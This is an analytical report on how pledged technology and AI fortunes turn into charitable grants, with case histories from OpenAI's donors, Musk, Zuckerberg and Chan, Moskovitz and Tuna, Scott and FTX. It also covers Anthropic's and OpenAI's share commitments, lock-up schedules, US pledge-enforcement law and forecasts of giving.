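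Other differences point the opposite way. Nobody in the Danish study had to give up control of a company. The experiments lasted weeks and the pledgers' records cover about ten years, while a founder in their forties could put off giving for another forty years. A founder who publicly announces a pledge also gets credit for it immediately, as people in the laboratory did when they agreed to give $5, but far more of it.

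The finding that probably applies best to pledged fortunes is that people keep a promise more easily when they only have to decide once. Breman's donors agreed once, and their payments went up. Giving What We Can's members have to decide again every year, and most stop recording gifts within a few years. A founder who irrevocably transfers all the promised shares to a foundation can't drop out later, while one who plans to give a little each year for decades will have many chances to stop.

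Founders Pledge's members are the nearest comparison for the wealth at Anthropic and OpenAI, because they promise a share of their stock before they know what it will be worth. Anthropic's co-founders have done the same, but they can change their minds. They have also promised 80% publicly, whereas a Founders Pledge commitment is private unless the member announces it. Anthropic's co-founders therefore risk more damage to their reputations if they don't pay, but face less pressure from a contract. No study has compared how reputational and contractual pressure affect people this rich.

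## Case histories of promised technology fortunes

Founders Pledge doesn't publish how much its members owe after an exit, so the most detailed evidence of how technology fortunes become grants comes from individual donors. This section covers six cases, chosen only because tax filings, court testimony and the donors' own statements document them unusually well. They show ways a promise can go wrong but not how often it does, because lawsuits and bankruptcies leave far more records than founders who quietly pay.

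### OpenAI's first billion

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory funded by donations. The founding announcement, which the Future of Life Institute (2015) republished, named nine donors: Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, the Indian technology company Infosys, and YC Research, a nonprofit that Altman had set up. Together they had "committed $1 billion", although OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. The announcement gave no dates and no amounts for individual donors.

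The $1 billion figure was partly for show. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, according to a statement that OpenAI (2024) published after Musk sued. Musk wrote in an email that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless". He proposed $1 billion and offered to cover whatever the others didn't provide. OpenAI chose which emails to release, but Musk conceded in court in 2026 that he had said he would commit "up to a billion dollars", according to Techyes' *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026), a copy of The Verge's trial coverage.

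The nonprofit's tax returns, collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, show what arrived.

| Year | Donations received | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million |
| 2020 | $2.7 million | $13.0 million |
| 2021–24 | $5.0 million | $13.3 million |

The donations add up to $138 million, or 14% of the promise, and some of that came from donors who had pledged nothing in 2015. Techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* lists the major donors for 2018, including Hoffman's foundation and Amazon Web Services, which were both in the original group. It also lists donors from outside that group: Gabe Newell of the games company Valve, Good Ventures (Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation) and Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm Alameda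 Research. Fidelity Charitable is on the list too, so some of the money came from donor-advised funds whose owners the list doesn't identify.

YC Research gave nothing, according to Business2Community's summary of a TechCrunch review of the filings. Altman's early support included a $10 million loan, which can keep a charity running but has to be repaid. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* lists the loan among the nonprofit's assets.

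Musk said he contributed $38 million. That is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it raised "less than $45M" from him and more than $90 million from everyone else. Under Musk's offer to make up the difference, he would have owed about $900 million.

Musk and OpenAI disagree about why he stopped giving. OpenAI says he withheld money in late 2017 during negotiations over a for-profit company, in which he wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. Musk testified that he had lost faith in the mission. The loss of his money left OpenAI badly short. It ended 2017 with net assets of $7.1 million and spent $51.5 million the next year, so its reserves would have covered about seven weeks. Hoffman paid for salaries and operations in the meantime. When Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI announced that he would "continue to donate". It aimed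 to raise $100 million that year and got half of that.

Paying in instalments gave Musk leverage he wouldn't have had if he had given all the money at the start. A charity that hires staff on the strength of a pledge can lose the money in any later disagreement with the donor, who doesn't have to break a contract to withhold it.

The full $1 billion might not have kept OpenAI a pure nonprofit. Its leaders had concluded in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing, and Musk told them the same in 2018. They set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and sought money from investors. After the October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held a stake in the company worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. That is about 130 times the original promise, but the stake's value depends on the company's share price.

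Musk's lawsuit concerned the $38 million he did give OpenAI, so it didn't test whether anybody can enforce a pledge like his. He argued that he had given the money on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that a judge allowed the claim to go to trial. At trial, the unpaid rest of the billion he had promised only embarrassed him on the witness stand. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune (2026).

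### The Musk Foundation

Musk's own foundation, by contrast, has received plenty of money, but most of what it grants goes to another organisation he founded.

Elon Musk signed the Giving Pledge in 2012, two years after his electric car company, Tesla, went public. He made his largest transfers to his foundation much later, giving it Tesla shares worth about $5.7 billion in 2021 and another $2.25 billion in 2022. These figures come from Novaknown's *The World's Richest Man Gives Away Less Than You Do* (2026), a hostile blog post that cites the foundation's filings. Forbes put his wealth at $812 billion on November 21, 2026, so his fulfilment rate from these gifts is about 1%, though they were a larger share of his fortune when he made them.

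The Musk Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for 2024 lists $474 million in grants. Of that, $370 million went to The Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a school in Bastrop, Texas, and shares a post office box with the Musk Foundation. Another $35 million went to Fidelity Charitable. The remaining $69 million, or 15%, went to about 50 hospitals, disaster-relief groups, schools and other organizations.

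The pattern held in 2025. *Elon Musk's $16 billion foundation gave away $400 million in 2025* (Tronco, 2026) reports that more than $310 million went to The Foundation and $20 million to a donor-advised fund at Fidelity Charitable over which Musk has advisory control. That leaves at most about $70 million for other recipients, less than 0.5% of the Musk Foundation's $16 billion in assets.

The whole amount counts towards the Musk Foundation's legally required payout. The school is classed as a public charity, so no law requires it to spend what it receives. Citing the school's tax return, Novaknown reports that the school spent $767,579 in the year to June 2025 and ended the year with $780 million. At that pace the money would last about a thousand years. Musk plans to add a university, which would cost far more than a small school, so the money may have a purpose. So far, though, most of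 the grants have only moved Tesla shares from one Musk organisation to another.

The 2024 return also shows how the payout rule's one-year delay works at a large foundation. The Musk Foundation's assets averaged $9.0 billion in 2024, so it owed $446 million for that year. But $422 million of its 2024 payout went towards its 2023 obligation, and it carried $394 million of the 2024 obligation, still unpaid, into 2025. Its grants in 2025 came to just under $400 million, so it seems to have paid off the 2024 obligation and put almost nothing towards the one for 2025. If its assets averaged $12 billion in 2025, it must pay about $590 million by the end of 2026.

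Little suggests that the foundation is looking for more recipients. It has no employees. Musk and Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, each report working on it for an hour a week, and the third director reports six minutes a week.

*La falsa beneficenza di Elon Musk* (2026), Internazionale's translation of an article in The Economist, reports that the website of Musk's foundation lists AI safety among its causes. Yet none of the foundation's 2024 grants went to an organisation devoted to AI safety. The closest was $1.5 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for unspecified research. Musk was one of the field's first large donors, giving $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, so a charity could reasonably have expected more from him as his fortune grew. The foundation's stated causes and his past grants were poor guides to what it funded in 2024.

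### Zuckerberg and Chan's 99%

Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan promised much more than the Giving Pledge requires. In December 2015, in a letter to their newborn daughter, they said they would give 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives to "advancing human potential and promoting equality". The shares were then worth about $45 billion. Facebook had gone public in May 2012, so they could already sell their shares.

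The regulatory filing that came with the letter was far more cautious. Facebook told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Zuckerberg would sell or give away no more than $1 billion of stock a year for the next three years and meant to keep his voting majority for the foreseeable future. That annual limit was about 2% of his holding, so anyone who read the filing could tell that most of the money was decades away.

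Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan chose an LLC, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, to hold the shares they had pledged. Within a year, in September 2016, they promised $3 billion over a decade towards curing, preventing or managing all disease, including $600 million for Biohub, a research institute in San Francisco. The 2025 audit of the Giving Pledge still put their fulfilment rate at about 5%. They have not broken their pledge, because they gave themselves a lifetime to fulfil it and were both around 40 at the time of the audit.

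The initiative's priorities changed. In its first years it spent heavily on schools, housing and criminal justice as well as science. It later pulled back from much of its work outside science, and in 2025 a free school for low-income families that Chan had co-founded in East Palo Alto announced that it would close the following year. In November 2025 the couple said that Biohub, by then a network of institutes, would be the main focus of their giving, with AI models of human biology at the centre of its work. They expected it to need about $1 billion a year.

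This differs from Musk's grants to his school, because Biohub employs scientists and spends its money. But for an organisation working on schools or housing, the outcome was much the same as an unpaid pledge. The original promise to advance human potential could cover almost any charitable project, so nobody could point to a broken commitment when the priorities changed.

The turn to AI did not bring the money to AI safety either. Biohub uses AI to study cells and disease. A donor can run a company that builds AI and give billions to AI projects without funding alignment or governance work.

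### Moskovitz, Tuna and Good Ventures

Dustin Moskovitz, another Facebook co-founder, and his wife Cari Tuna have done much more for AI safety with a far smaller fortune. They signed the Giving Pledge in 2010 and launched Good Ventures in 2011, the year before Facebook went public. Tuna left journalism to work on their giving full-time. Their partnership with the charity evaluator GiveWell grew into Open Philanthropy, a separate organisation with its own research staff that advised them on grants. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

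Grants began slowly, even with a full-time donor and a head start. The couple made fairly small gifts for the first few years while they learned, and their giving reached roughly $100 million a year in about 2016. By 2023, Open Philanthropy was recommending about $750 million a year in grants.

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in March 2026, gives comparisons that imply total grants of about $4 billion and a remaining fortune of about $10 billion for Moskovitz. (Transformer is an AI news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.) Dividing the $4 billion by the $14 billion total gives a fulfilment rate of about 29%. This is approximate because some of the $4 billion came from other donors, including part of the more than $300 million that Coefficient says it has raised from other donors for global health. In the other direction,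 the calculation leaves out money that the couple have put into their foundation but that it hasn't yet granted.

That is several times the rate for Zuckerberg and Chan. Their wealth came from the same company and the same listing, so lock-ups and tax can't explain the difference. Moskovitz had left Facebook by 2008 and had no controlling stake to protect, which may have made it easier to part with shares. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, also had professionals do much of the work of choosing grants.

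Their record with OpenAI shows that an announcement can be a poor guide to who will pay. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years. Good Ventures had not been among the nine donors behind the $1 billion promise, but it gave almost as much as Musk. The grant also came with influence. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, is listed as a director in OpenAI's tax returns from 2017 to 2021.

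Steady donors can still cut back. When technology shares fell in 2022, Open Philanthropy reduced its planned support for GiveWell's recommendations that year from $500 million to $350 million. The original figure was tentative, and $350 million was still more than the year before, but a charity that had budgeted for its share of $500 million would have been short. In 2024 Good Ventures also withdrew from several smaller causes, including invertebrate welfare and the possible moral status of digital minds. Those fields had few other funders, so one couple's decision affected them more than a similar decision would affect a hospital.

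### MacKenzie Scott's direct giving

MacKenzie Scott gave faster than any of the others, without building a large organisation. Her 2019 divorce from Jeff Bezos left her with about 4% of Amazon, worth more than $35 billion. Amazon had been public since 1997, so she didn't have to wait for it to list. She signed the Giving Pledge that May and promised to keep giving "until the safe is empty".

In July 2020, a year after her divorce, MacKenzie Scott announced gifts of $1.7 billion to 116 organisations. She announced another $4.2 billion to 384 organisations that December, and $2.7 billion to 286 in June 2021. These gifts totalled $8.6 billion within about two years of the divorce settlement. She has continued to give, and may by now have given away more than half of her fortune.

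Scott skipped several steps that slow other donors. Advisers, including the Bridgespan Group, researched charities quietly, so most recipients never wrote an application. She typically made one large up-front gift that the charity could spend on anything, instead of a series of payments tied to particular projects. Paying up front also meant she could not withhold later payments, as Musk did with OpenAI in 2017.

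Critics objected to the quick gifts because she at first published little about how she chose recipients or how much each received. She later put a database of her gifts online. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a research group, surveyed recipients over three years, and most said the money had strengthened their organisations. This is reassuring evidence about financial trouble, which would be hard to hide, but weaker evidence of how much good the gifts did, because charities have good reason to speak well of a donor who might give again.

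Amazon's shares kept rising while MacKenzie Scott gave her money away, so even a donor who gives as fast as she does can take a long time to spend down a fortune.

She also gave mostly to established charities that had the staff and programmes to use a large gift. A donor who copies her method can't fund a young field as quickly unless its organisations are ready for the money.

### The FTX Future Fund

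Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019, said he would give away nearly all his fortune, which Forbes put at about $26 billion at its peak. He was part of effective altruism, a movement whose members look for the ways of giving that do the most good, and AI safety was one of his main causes.

The FTX Foundation opened its Future Fund in February 2022. The fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it had committed $132 million in 262 grants and investments, partly by letting more than 100 outside experts recommend grants. By September the total was about $160 million. No other donor discussed here made so many grants in the field so soon after an announcement.

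Bankman-Fried never had a secure claim to the money, because FTX had used its customers' deposits to support Alameda Research. FTX went bankrupt on November 11, 2022, a day after the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its grant commitments. The $160 million therefore overstates what charities received, and even the full amount would have been 0.6% of Bankman-Fried's peak wealth.

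Recipients could lose money in two ways. Some had hired people or signed leases expecting grants that never came. Others had to consider giving back what they had already received, because under US bankruptcy law an insolvent company's estate can often reclaim gifts made in the two years before it failed. A charity that acted in good faith has little defence, since it gave the company nothing of equal value in return. In December 2022 FTX's new managers asked recipients of its donations to return them voluntarily and threatened to sue those who didn't.

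Effective Ventures, which housed several of the movement's best-known projects, agreed to repay $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX's companies in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, decided to return a $1.25 million grant. Open Philanthropy invited applications from organisations that had lost FTX money, which eased the loss for some of them.

The collapse is an imperfect guide to what would happen if AI shares crashed. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that nobody would claw back donations of legitimately earned Anthropic stock, even if the whole industry collapsed. He is probably right about gifts that charities have already received. But a crash would wipe out promised gifts as thoroughly as a fraud would, and an organisation that had expanded in anticipation of them would face the same layoffs.

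FTX had also bought a large stake in Anthropic for about $500 million. The bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion and used the money to repay creditors. Some of the wealth that might have paid for AI safety grants did exist, but FTX's customers had a better claim to it.

### Years from liquidity to large grants

The table shows how long each donor took, after their wealth became liquid, to make or commit about $100 million of grants in a single year. Transfers to a donor's own foundation or to a donor-advised fund don't count.

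| Donor | Wealth became liquid | First year of large grants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacKenzie Scott | 2019, divorce settlement | 2020 | 1 year |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | 2012, Facebook's listing | about 2016 | about 4 years |
| Zuckerberg and Chan | 2012, Facebook's listing | 2016 or 2017 | 4 to 5 years |
| Elon Musk | 2010, Tesla's listing | 2021 | 11 years |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | FTX never listed | 2022 | not measurable |
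| OpenAI's 2015 donors | varied; several were already rich | never; the peak was $49.9 million in 2018 | none |

The dates when donors passed the $100 million mark make some of them look more generous than they are. Musk passed it in 2021, but in 2024 his foundation gave only $69 million to recipients other than the school and Fidelity Charitable. The mark is also much easier to reach with a fortune of $100 billion than with one of $10 billion.

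Zuckerberg's situation is the closest to that of Anthropic's co-founders, because he was still running a fast-growing company when it went public and when he made his promise. If they took as long as he did, their first large grants would come in late 2030 or 2031. Scott gave much faster, but she was not running a company and could sell her shares from the start.

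## What Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments bind anyone to do

Anthropic and OpenAI stock worth about $430 billion is meant for charitable or public purposes. It consists of the shares that Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away, the shares that its employees have pledged (with the company's donation match), Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, and the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI. The founders could lawfully withdraw their promise, and Anthropic could probably take back its fund. Only the OpenAI Foundation's stake already belongs entirely to a charity.

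The table values Anthropic's shares at $87.64, the closing price on November 23, 2026. The OpenAI figure is from the end of 2025.

| Pool | Size | Value | Who controls it now | Can they take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | 1.35 billion shares | $118 billion | Each co-founder | Yes |
| Employees' pledged shares | about 240 million shares | $21 billion | Each employee, until the gift | Not after the gift |
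| Anthropic's match | about 560 million shares | $49 billion | Anthropic, until it pays | Depends on the plan's terms |
| Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million shares | $74 billion | Anthropic | Probably |
| OpenAI Foundation | about 26% of OpenAI, plus rights to more shares | $167 billion | The foundation's board | No |

The Anthropic rows add up to about 3 billion shares, or 18% of the company once stock options and similar rights are counted. That roughly matches Anthropic's statement in October that about 20% of its shares would go to the "public good", according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

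### The co-founders' 80%

Each Anthropic co-founder has pledged "80% of their personal equity in Anthropic" to philanthropic causes. Dario Amodei set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay on the risks of AI, and Anthropic repeated it in October in its S-1, the filing a company must make before selling shares to the public. The pledge covers only that equity, although the Associated Press described it as 80% of their wealth.

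In the same filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Canelakes reports that the founders have not decided on timing, amounts or recipients. Sataua adds that they could give through charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other vehicles. A founder could keep the pledge by giving every promised share to causes unrelated to AI safety.

This cautious wording is weak evidence of what the founders intend. A company uses its S-1 to warn investors about what might not happen, and its lawyers would be unlikely to let seven people's personal plans appear there as firm obligations. The wording matters because it is public notice to charities that they should not count on the money.

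The term "philanthropic causes" is broad enough to cover donations to Trump Accounts, a children's savings programme. According to Pollard, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that at least one co-founder would make such a donation within weeks.

### Employees' shares and the match

Anthropic matches shares that its employees give to charity, on terms that depend on when they joined. For early employees, it adds three shares for each one they give, on up to half of their stock. For later hires, it adds one share for each one they give, on up to a quarter of their equity grant. Anthropic kept the old terms for early employees when it reduced the match for new hires.

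If an early employee has 100,000 shares and gives the maximum of 50,000, Anthropic adds 150,000, so charity receives 200,000 shares, twice the employee's original holding. A later hire with the same holding can give at most 25,000 shares, and Anthropic adds another 25,000, so charity receives 50,000, a quarter as many.

About half of the staff take part. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock at $95 a share, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion, an average of 2.3 to 1. If every pledge gets one of the two ratios, about two-thirds of the pledged stock must be matched 3 to 1, so early employees will decide where most of this money goes.

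With 5,300 employees, the estimate implies an average of about $8 million in pledged shares per participant at the November 23 price. A few early employees with large equity grants probably account for much of the total, which may also include pledges by people who have since left.

Anthropic pays its match in Class N shares, which carry almost no voting rights. That should matter little to a charity, because these shares generally convert into ordinary Class A shares when sold to an outsider.

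The match has already affected Anthropic's accounts. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company showed prospective investors a large non-cash expense connected with its charitable giving. Companies normally record such an expense when they have handed over the shares or promised them without conditions, so Anthropic's accountants seem to treat at least part of the match as something the company owes.

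Some employees have already put shares into donor-advised funds and can't reclaim them. Pledged shares still in an employee's own account are less certain to be donated, because the employee may be able to withdraw the pledge. Anthropic owes no match on those shares until the employee donates them.

### A fund that Anthropic still owns

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced the Public Benefit Fund on October 18, with 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval. The company has since contributed the shares. It says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or distribute money directly to particular groups, such as workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It does not promise any money for AI safety.

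The board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time Anthropic's value rises 50% above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offering price, so the first increase could come at about $124.50 a share. If the board then added the 2%, the fund would roughly double, from $70 billion (5% of the company at $83 a share) to about $148 billion (7% at $124.50). The stock opened at $111.50 on its first day of trading, within 12% of $124.50, then fell.

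The board has discretion over the increases and everything else about the fund. Anthropic chose a wholly owned LLC over a charity so that it could switch between different forms of giving, and an LLC's owner can normally take the shares back. Anthropic has promised more details of the fund's governance, which could include limits on its power to take back the shares, but it has not announced any such limits yet.

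Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's Anthropic stock for lobbying or political giving. That excludes some AI governance work, although the company can still pay for such work in other ways. In 2026 it gave $40 million from outside the fund to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

### What the OpenAI Foundation owns and has paid

The OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of OpenAI when the company restructured in October 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) lists the foundation's holdings at the end of that year as $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. Both figures are estimates rather than market prices because OpenAI was a private company.

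The foundation can't spend the $26.8 billion any time soon. When OpenAI announced the restructuring, it said the foundation would receive these additional shares only if the share price had risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in about 2040. For charities interested in grants before then, the relevant figure is the $140.2 billion.

OpenAI also announced that the OpenAI Foundation would initially commit $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", but it set no deadline. The foundation describes AI resilience as practical technical solutions that maximise AI's benefits and minimise its risks. This could include alignment research, but also a lot of cybersecurity and biosecurity work that people in AI safety wouldn't consider part of their field.

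In 2025 the OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million, or 0.02% of its year-end assets, to more than 200 organisations. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars of that, according to 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of New York Times reporting. The foundation had promised to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, and it has met that promise only if approved grants count before they are paid.

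Even $1 billion is only 0.6% of the $167 billion. A private foundation with assets of that size would have to distribute about $8.2 billion a year under the 5% rule. But OpenAI's nonprofit has long filed its tax returns as a public charity, and public charities have no minimum payout.

### When Anthropic's shares can move

The public offering turned very little of this wealth into cash. Anthropic (2026) announced that existing holders were selling 23.6 million of the 980 million shares on offer, worth just under $2 billion at $83 each. Nearly everyone else signed lock-up agreements, which cover about 15.5 billion shares, including shares that could be issued under options and similar rights.

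These shares become available in stages. The calendar below combines MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) with the final dates Canelakes reports. The lock-ups start on November 18, 2026, the date of the prospectus.

| Date | Shares that leave the lock-up |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | Up to 315 million held by directors, officers, consultants and current and former employees, but not founders |
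| December 15, 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | Up to 303 million |
| January 19, 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| February 2, 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| Just after the results for 2026 | About 1.7 billion |
| By May 17, 2027 (180 days) | The rest for most holders |
| Around May 17, 2027 | Part of the founders' shares |
| By November 18, 2027 (365 days) | The rest of the founders' shares |

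More shares become eligible for sale roughly every two weeks after each earnings report. The 180-day lock-up could also end early, after the results for the first quarter of 2027, and the founders' lock-up could end after the third-quarter results.

By February 2, the releases cover about a tenth of the locked shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that Anthropic capped the first-day release for employees at 10% of their locked securities. Many employees therefore have to wait until spring.

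AI safety organisations can therefore expect the first large gifts from employees no earlier than the second quarter of 2027, and the first large gifts of founders' stock no earlier than mid-May, though nobody is obliged to give then.

Charities that receive the shares will also need time to sell them. The four Anthropic rows in the first table total 3 billion shares, while the whole offering, the largest ever, was 1.127 billion, including the extra stock the underwriters bought. If many recipients tried to sell in the same few weeks, they would probably push down the price of the shares they still held.

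### How the founders can give shares and keep their votes

Founders who want to keep control of their companies, as Mark Zuckerberg did, often have to hold on to shares, but Anthropic's founders don't. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share, held by an LLC whose only initial members are the seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, however many ordinary shares the founders own. It has no economic rights, so it adds nothing to what they have pledged.

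A co-founder can stay in the LLC by keeping 2% of the Class A shares they held at the offering. Together, the seven would need to keep about 34 million shares. After giving away 80%, they would still have about 338 million, ten times the minimum. They would lose the ordinary votes attached to the shares they gave away, perhaps a tenth of the total, but the Class F share carries a majority of votes by itself.

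The limits on the founders' control don't depend on how much they give. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will still largely run the company, since they can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The trust takes over once enough founders have left, which according to Fortune's October 2026 account of the share structure means fewer than three founders in the LLC for 90 days.

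This arrangement removes one of the usual reasons for delay, the need to protect the company from outside shareholders, which is perhaps the hardest for an outsider to dispute. It also makes the founders' behaviour easier to interpret, because they won't be able to give that reason if they have transferred almost nothing by the end of 2028. It doesn't give them more time or help them agree on what to fund.

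Similarly, the OpenAI Foundation could sell shares to pay for grants without giving up control, because it appoints OpenAI's board through special rights rather than through the size of its stake.

### When US law enforces a promise to charity

Under American law, shares that a donor has handed over belong to the charity, subject to any conditions the donor attached. A promise to give shares is much harder to enforce, because contract law mainly enforces exchanges and a donor normally gets nothing in return.

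Courts have often stretched this rule to help charities. In 1921 Mary Yates Johnston promised Allegheny College $5,000, payable after her death. She paid $1,000 early and later withdrew her promise of the rest. New York's highest court ruled in 1927 that her estate owed the college the remaining $4,000. The court reasoned that by accepting the first payment, the college had taken on a duty to set up a memorial fund in her name, which made the promise part of an exchange.

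Other courts have asked whether the charity acted on the promise. In *Grand Lodge v. Farnham* (1886), California's Supreme Court held that donors could withdraw a pledge until the charity had spent money or taken on a liability because of it. Planning to spend the money may not be enough. A dying man in Massachusetts told his rabbi that he would give the synagogue $25,000, and the congregation budgeted the money for a library. In 1989, the state's highest court refused to make his estate pay.

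The rule most favorable to charities comes from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of American contract law. It would make a pledge to a charity binding even if nobody acted on it. Iowa's Supreme Court adopted a draft of this rule in 1974, when it ordered a telephone company to pay a college the $15,000 it had pledged. Most states have not followed Iowa.

Under all these rules, a charity has to show that the donor promised it something reasonably definite. It also has to be willing to sue, and charities rarely want to take a living donor to court, because other donors would notice. Several of the best-known cases are against estates.

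### How the four pools would fare in court

A court would almost certainly not enforce the co-founders' pledge. They haven't named a charity, so no charity can show that they promised it anything. An AI safety institute that hired 50 people in the hope of receiving Anthropic money would also struggle to argue that it had reasonably relied on the pledge, because Anthropic had told the public that the founders could revoke it.

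Anthropic's $50 million promise to the San Francisco Foundation looks much more enforceable than the founders' pledge, because it has a recipient, an amount and a period that ends in 2027. The foundation has started to make grants. However, the promise is less than a two-thousandth of the size of the founders' pledge.

The donation match may be more binding than an ordinary charitable pledge, because employees give Anthropic something in return. Some probably took or kept their jobs partly because of the match, and an employee who donates shares to qualify for it has done what the company asked. If Anthropic then refused to match the gift, the employee could plausibly sue for breach of contract. The outcome would depend on the plan's terms, and companies commonly reserve the right to change such plans for future gifts.

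No charity has a claim on the Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over that duty, and in a listed company they need to own at least 2% of the stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Many investors could meet that test, but they would be unlikely to demand that Anthropic give away more of its shares. If they did, the directors could answer that they were serving the public in another way.

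The OpenAI Foundation can't divert its stake to private benefit, because charities must use their assets for charitable purposes. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can go to court to enforce this, and both examined the 2025 restructuring before it went ahead. They have much less power over how fast the foundation gives. It hasn't promised the $25 billion to any particular organisation, so no would-be recipient can sue for a share, and an attorney general would struggle to show that a charity was breaking the law by giving slowly. Organisations with approved but unpaid grants have a stronger claim, especially if they have signed agreements.

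### The proposal to make the pledges binding

After Amodei's essay, some people in the effective altruism movement proposed asking or pressing Anthropic's founders to make their pledges legally binding. They were worried by the audit's finding that only 36% of the Giving Pledge's deceased signers had given away half their wealth.

The proposal got a friendly reception. One supporter wanted a binding version of the Giving Pledge for everyone, and thought the simplest way to do this was for donors to change their wills when they signed. They conceded that some donors' plans and finances are too complicated to write into a contract, and that even a binding pledge would probably be reversible in practice. Another participant said Anthropic deserves some credit because many of its employees have already made irreversible gifts to donor-advised funds.

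A will would do little for AI safety. The founders could rewrite it at any time, unless they also signed a contract not to, and the money might not arrive for 40 years. A contract like the ones Founders Pledge uses would help more. Each founder could promise a fixed number of shares to a named foundation or donor-advised fund by a certain date, and choose the grants later. Because the promise would be in shares, not dollars, a fall in the share price couldn't leave a founder owing more than they had.

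A sincere donor might have ordinary reasons to refuse to make a pledge binding. If a founder's private foundation pays a binding pledge that the founder personally owes to a charity, the IRS generally treats the payment as self-dealing, which can bring heavy tax penalties, because the foundation has paid its donor's debt. Advisers therefore often tell donors to keep their pledges non-binding, which may partly explain the wording in the S-1. A promise to fund the foundation itself would avoid this problem. Lock-up agreements also often prohibit contracts to dispose of shares, so the founders might have to wait until 2027 to sign one.

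The experiments on small donations suggest that demanding binding terms could put some donors off. That is less of a worry here because the founders have already pledged publicly, and their pledge would still stand if they declined to sign a contract.

The founders could also skip the contract and transfer the shares as soon as the lock-up allows. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally, a spokesperson told the New York Times. They can't take the shares back, but they haven't disclosed which nonprofit holds them, so outsiders can't look up what it pays out.

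## Forecasts of how much the AI fortunes will give

Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the AI fortunes would soon add about $37 billion a year to philanthropy. In November, TechCrunch estimated that Anthropic's charitable commitments could be worth $156 billion. Ransohoff's figure is yearly spending from three pools of money, while TechCrunch's is the total value of certain shares, with no estimate of when it would be spent.

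Ransohoff applied the same payout rate to every donor. Using a separate rate for each pool, based on how similar donors have behaved, lowers the $37 billion to about $24 billion. At December 2026 share prices, the same method gives about $15 billion in 2027 and roughly $30 billion a year from 2028 to 2030.

### How Ransohoff reached $37 billion

Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, forecast annual giving by multiplying the money available by the share that donors might spend each year. The largest pool was the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI, worth $220 billion when the company was valued at about $850 billion.

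For Anthropic's co-founders, she assumed they owned 13% of a company worth $900 billion and would give away 80% of their stake, or about $90 billion. For employees, she started with someone else's estimate that their donor-advised funds held $20 billion to $40 billion when Anthropic was worth $350 billion. Scaled to a $900 billion valuation, that is $51 billion to $103 billion, and she chose $60 billion to be cautious. The three pools add up to $370 billion, and 10% of that is $37 billion.

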